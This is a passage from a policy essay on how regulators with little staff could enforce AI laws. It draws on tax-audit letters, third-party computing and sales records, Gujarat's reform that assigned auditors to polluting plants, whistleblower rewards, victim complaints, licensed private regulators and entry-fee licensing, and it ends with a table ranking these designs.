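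Regulators can also write to firms directly. The best evidence comes from a Danish income tax experiment, described in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority randomly chose half of more than 40,000 taxpayers for a thorough audit and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter threatening an audit. People who received letters reported more income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. People the authority had already audited also reported more.

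This suggests a way for New York City to use its few reviews. The city conducts only 16 a year across thousands of employers. But it could tell 400 named employers that it will review 16 of them, which gives each a 4% chance of review. Under the earlier assumption that an audit costs $20,000, a 3.7% chance is enough to make complying cheaper than not complying for an employer that faces the maximum fine. The city could move on to another 400 the following year. This works only if reviewers recognise the breaches they see and the city imposes fines near the maximum.

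### Records that the firm does not write

The Danish audits also showed that people evade much less tax on income that someone else reports. Danish employers tell the tax authority what they pay each worker, and a computer can compare their figures with the worker's own return. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that employers and other third parties reported, and on 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income. Together these figures imply that Danes evaded tax on about 2% of their income, and that nearly nine tenths of this evasion was on income that no third party reported.

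A third-party report raises the detection probability in the deterrence condition almost to certainty for the item it covers, without needing an inspector. It also helps that an employer gains little by lying for its worker.

AI laws mostly depend on self-reporting, even for the amount of computing that decides whether a law applies. A cloud provider's bills would be one independent record. If a developer declared 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the bills implied 1.5 × 10²⁵, an official would know the developer had probably crossed the EU's threshold.

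Many large developers own their data centres, so no cloud provider keeps a record of their use. Officials could instead use chip makers' sales records to estimate the most computation each developer could have done. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a company with 2,000 Nvidia H100s could perform at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is a quarter of California's threshold, so the state could rule this company out. A company with 100,000 of these chips could pass the threshold in about a month. The sales records wouldn't prove that it had, but officials could use them to decide which companies to question.

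For hiring software, vendors' customer lists would do what employers' reports do in the Danish system. Suppose vendors reported 500 customers in New York City and 60 of them had published an audit. The city would then have 440 employers to question, instead of an unknown number.

Third-party records help an inspectorate check facts that someone outside the firm observes in the normal course of business, such as wages, computing use and sales. They don't help it check whether a developer tested a model as its safety framework requires, because nobody outside the developer observes that. The records are also unreliable if the third party has reasons to help the firm, as a cloud provider might if it had invested in the developer.

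### Auditors who do not depend on the firm

The companies could let an auditor inside. In Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when plants no longer choose or pay the auditor.

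The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the roughly 40,000 it cost to measure a typical textile plant's pollution properly. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the fund paid more accurate auditors up to 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

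Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than better auditors. Plants in the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less. This average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

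Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The pollution board usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so truthful audits threatened only those plants. About 30% of the plants filed no audit, with or without the reform. The experiment also cannot show which of its four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together.

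Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Its rules resemble Gujarat's old audit system more than the reformed one.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's reform | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a set rate | The developer |
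| Main safeguard | Loss of licence for false reports | Surprise repeat measurements, then pay for accuracy | No financial ties, no payment that depends on the result |
| What the regulator receives | Full report | Full report, and a summary of auditors' accuracy | No explicit right to the full report |

Latham & Watkins explain that the developer may not make payment depend on what the audit finds. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but that no state body has an explicit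 right to see the report.

Illinois could copy much of the reform cheaply, because it will have only about ten developers to audit. It could assign auditors from an approved list, collect the fees in a fund and have a second team repeat two of the ten audits each year, the same 20% share as in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one would at an AI company. Audits of whether a company followed its safety framework are harder to repeat, because two honest auditors may interpret a vague sentence in the framework differently.

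The AI companies' own arrangements give outsiders more access than most laws do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic likened them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

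Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could let the arrangements lapse, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its government examiners. Evaluators who want to stay may soften a report without being asked. METR has some protection, though, because dismissing it after a critical report would look bad. A company's right to redact a report matters less if someone independent can see what it removed. A law could give the AI Office or a state the unredacted version and let an arbiter settle disputes about what is confidential.

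*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models why access matters more than paperwork. An AI vendor chooses how much information to reveal and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer can monitor the product, but gains less from this if switching vendors is expensive. The vendor reveals only the minimum that buyers require, and spends too little on safety because few failures come to light. In the paper's illustrative example, harm occurs 60% of the time if the vendor does nothing, 37% when switching is very expensive, and 27% when it is cheaper. Adding strong independent audit rights reduces this to zero, assuming that an audit produces evidence that the regulator acts on.

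### Insiders

The AI Office's whistleblower channel is valuable because employees already have the access that inspectors lack. Some American states go further in protecting whistleblowers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California lets covered employees sue for retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee every month and brief directors every quarter. Employees there may also call the Attorney General's hotline. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower provisions.

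None of these laws appears to pay for information. The American securities regulator does, giving informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Under California's law, 30% of the maximum fine would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI engineer earns in a year and would be poor compensation for a ruined career. Under the EU's rules, a developer with a turnover of $10 billion risks a fine of $300 million, so a 10% reward would be $30 million. Rewards might also help enforce the rules on hiring software. A New York City employer that skipped the audit for a year could owe $546,500, so a recruiter who reported it would receive between $55,000 and $164,000 at the same rates.

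Large rewards attract weak or malicious tips that somebody has to read. Rewards are also useless against a seller who works alone, because there is no insider to report the breach.

### Victims

Complaints from victims also help inspectors find breaches without searching, but people complain only if they know that something happened to them. An applicant rejected by a scoring program must suspect that a program was used, know that a law applies, know where to complain and think it worth the effort. Suppose 5% suspect it, 10% of those know the law, and 20% of those complain. Then 1,000 rejected applicants produce one complaint. If all of them had received the legally required notice, the other two percentages would produce 20. An employer that leaves out the notice therefore also prevents most of the complaints that could expose the omission.

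The AI Office's most promising complaint channel is the one for companies that build products on other firms' models. A company that needs technical documents from a model's provider notices immediately if they don't arrive, and it has staff who know the law. Complaints should also work for people who find a faked intimate picture of themselves, although they may not know which program made it.

A complaint system shows where people notice harm, which need not be where most breaches are, as American wage enforcement has shown.

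Private lawsuits add enforcement that the state doesn't have to staff. But the American frontier AI laws leave penalties to state officials, and Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois, like New York, expressly bars private suits under its law. People injured by an AI system can still sue under older laws.

Burnat and Davidson's model suggests a reason to let victims sue. Liability for the harm itself gives a vendor a reason to prevent it even when nobody can prove which safety step the vendor skipped. A victim still has to know about the harm and trace it to the vendor, and the vendor must be able to pay. In hiring, fear of a suit also gives employers a reason to hide a bad audit result. Legislators could weaken that motive by giving employers that publish a poor result some months to fix the program before anyone can use the result in court.

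### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments stop inspecting most companies themselves. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every company in the market would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and could collect fines. They would compete on cost and convenience, while the government would check their results and could withdraw a licence.

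In Hadfield and Clark's main example, developers of frontier models would have to hire a licensed firm to attack their models and look for ways to get help with biological weapons from them. A panel of experts would decide which firms test well enough for a licence. A firm could hold licences in several countries, so developers would not need a separate inspection in each.

Hadfield and Clark expect the government to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Suppose ten regulators had 100 clients each, and officials checked 20 clients of each, 200 checks in all. If a regulator wrongly approved 29% of its clients (the error rate in Gujarat's old system), the chance that none of the 20 checks would find a wrong approval would be about 0.1%. If it wrongly approved 5%, the chance would be 36%. A small inspectorate could quickly identify a very lax regulator, but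 not a slightly lax one. This assumes that officials recognise a breach when they see one.

The proposal has the same weakness as Gujarat's old system, since companies choose and pay those who police them. It therefore depends on the government's willingness to withdraw licences. Hadfield and Clark cite two failures of private or delegated oversight: the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the American aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing before two 737 MAX crashes. They also accept that competition needs enough customers. If five regulators shared ten frontier developers, each would lose half its income when one client left, and would find it hard to be strict.

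Hiring software looks like a better fit than frontier models. It has many vendors, and officials can measure results such as the rates at which a program selects men and women. They cannot measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, so for frontier models they would have to judge a regulator's methods instead. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still struggle to reach bad actors who use open models.

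### Making bad products unprofitable to enter

A regulator might not have to tell good providers from bad ones if the bad ones stayed out of the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to how its product performs in tests. The provider knows its product better than the regulator does, so it can predict whether it will earn back the fee.

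Suppose the fee is €100,000, and a provider earns €150,000 from the licence if its product passes and nothing if it fails. Because tests use limited data, they sometimes give the wrong result. A product that meets the standard passes 90% of the time and brings in €135,000 on average, so applying is worth the fee. A product that falls short passes 40% of the time and brings in €60,000 on average, so its provider stays out. The regulator has to run a test but never has to prove a breach. Because providers pay in advance, the scheme also works on those too poor to pay a fine, although it keeps out honest ones who can't raise the fee.

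Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can admit every compliant provider and deter every other one only if any random mixture of two products that break the rule also breaks it. For example, a rule might require a hiring program to select men and women at similar rates. One program selects 30% of men and 10% of women, and another does the reverse. Each breaks the rule, but a vendor that sends half of the applicants to each program selects 20% of both groups and passes. If the regulator tightens the rule to prevent this, it also shuts out some honest providers. Most AI laws are checklists of separate requirements, and such checklists usually fail this condition too.

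The scheme also assumes that providers act rationally and apply for a license. Someone who sells an unlicensed app avoids the fee and the test unless an app store or a payment firm refuses to do business with them.

### Ranking the designs

The table orders the designs by the number of public employees each needs. The staff figures are rough judgments, and the last is based on an assumed 50 checks per inspector each year.

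| Design | Public staff | Whom it can reach | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Almost none outside the courts | Developers and deployers with money, where victims can see the harm | Poor sellers; hidden harm |
| Press releases and letters | A few | Known deployers; developers with a reputation | Anonymous sellers |
| Independent records of computing and sales | A few analysts | Frontier developers; buyers of commercial software | Users of open models on their own machines |
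| Whistleblower channels | About ten for frontier developers | Frontier developers; large deployers | People who work alone |
| Assigned auditors with repeat checks | About ten for frontier developers | Frontier developers; large deployers | Firms that never file an audit |
| Entry fees and test-based licences | Tens | Sellers that need a licence to reach customers | Unlicensed sellers |
| Licensed private regulators | Tens per industry | Industries with many sellers and measurable results | Unlicensed sellers; very small industries |
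| Complaint tools | Grows with the number of complaints | Firms whose victims notice, especially business customers | Hidden harm |
| Inspections chosen by risk | 150 for 7,500 checks | Any deployer on a list | Deployers nobody has listed |

A regulator could oversee frontier developers through a combination of assigned auditors, whistleblower channels and computing records, with fewer people than the AI Office already employs. These designs work for open-weights publishers only if the publishers have staff or assets within the regulator's reach. None of the designs does much about people who modify open models at home.

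For deployers, the inspectorate would work in a different order, starting with vendors' sales lists because it needs names for both letters and inspections. It would then send the letters and inspect firms that didn't reply or gave an unconvincing answer, along with a random sample of the rest. Inspections need the most staff, but they can't be left out because publicity and letters depend on them. OSHA could publicise only violators it had already caught, and the Danish letters threatened audits that the tax authority was known to carry out.
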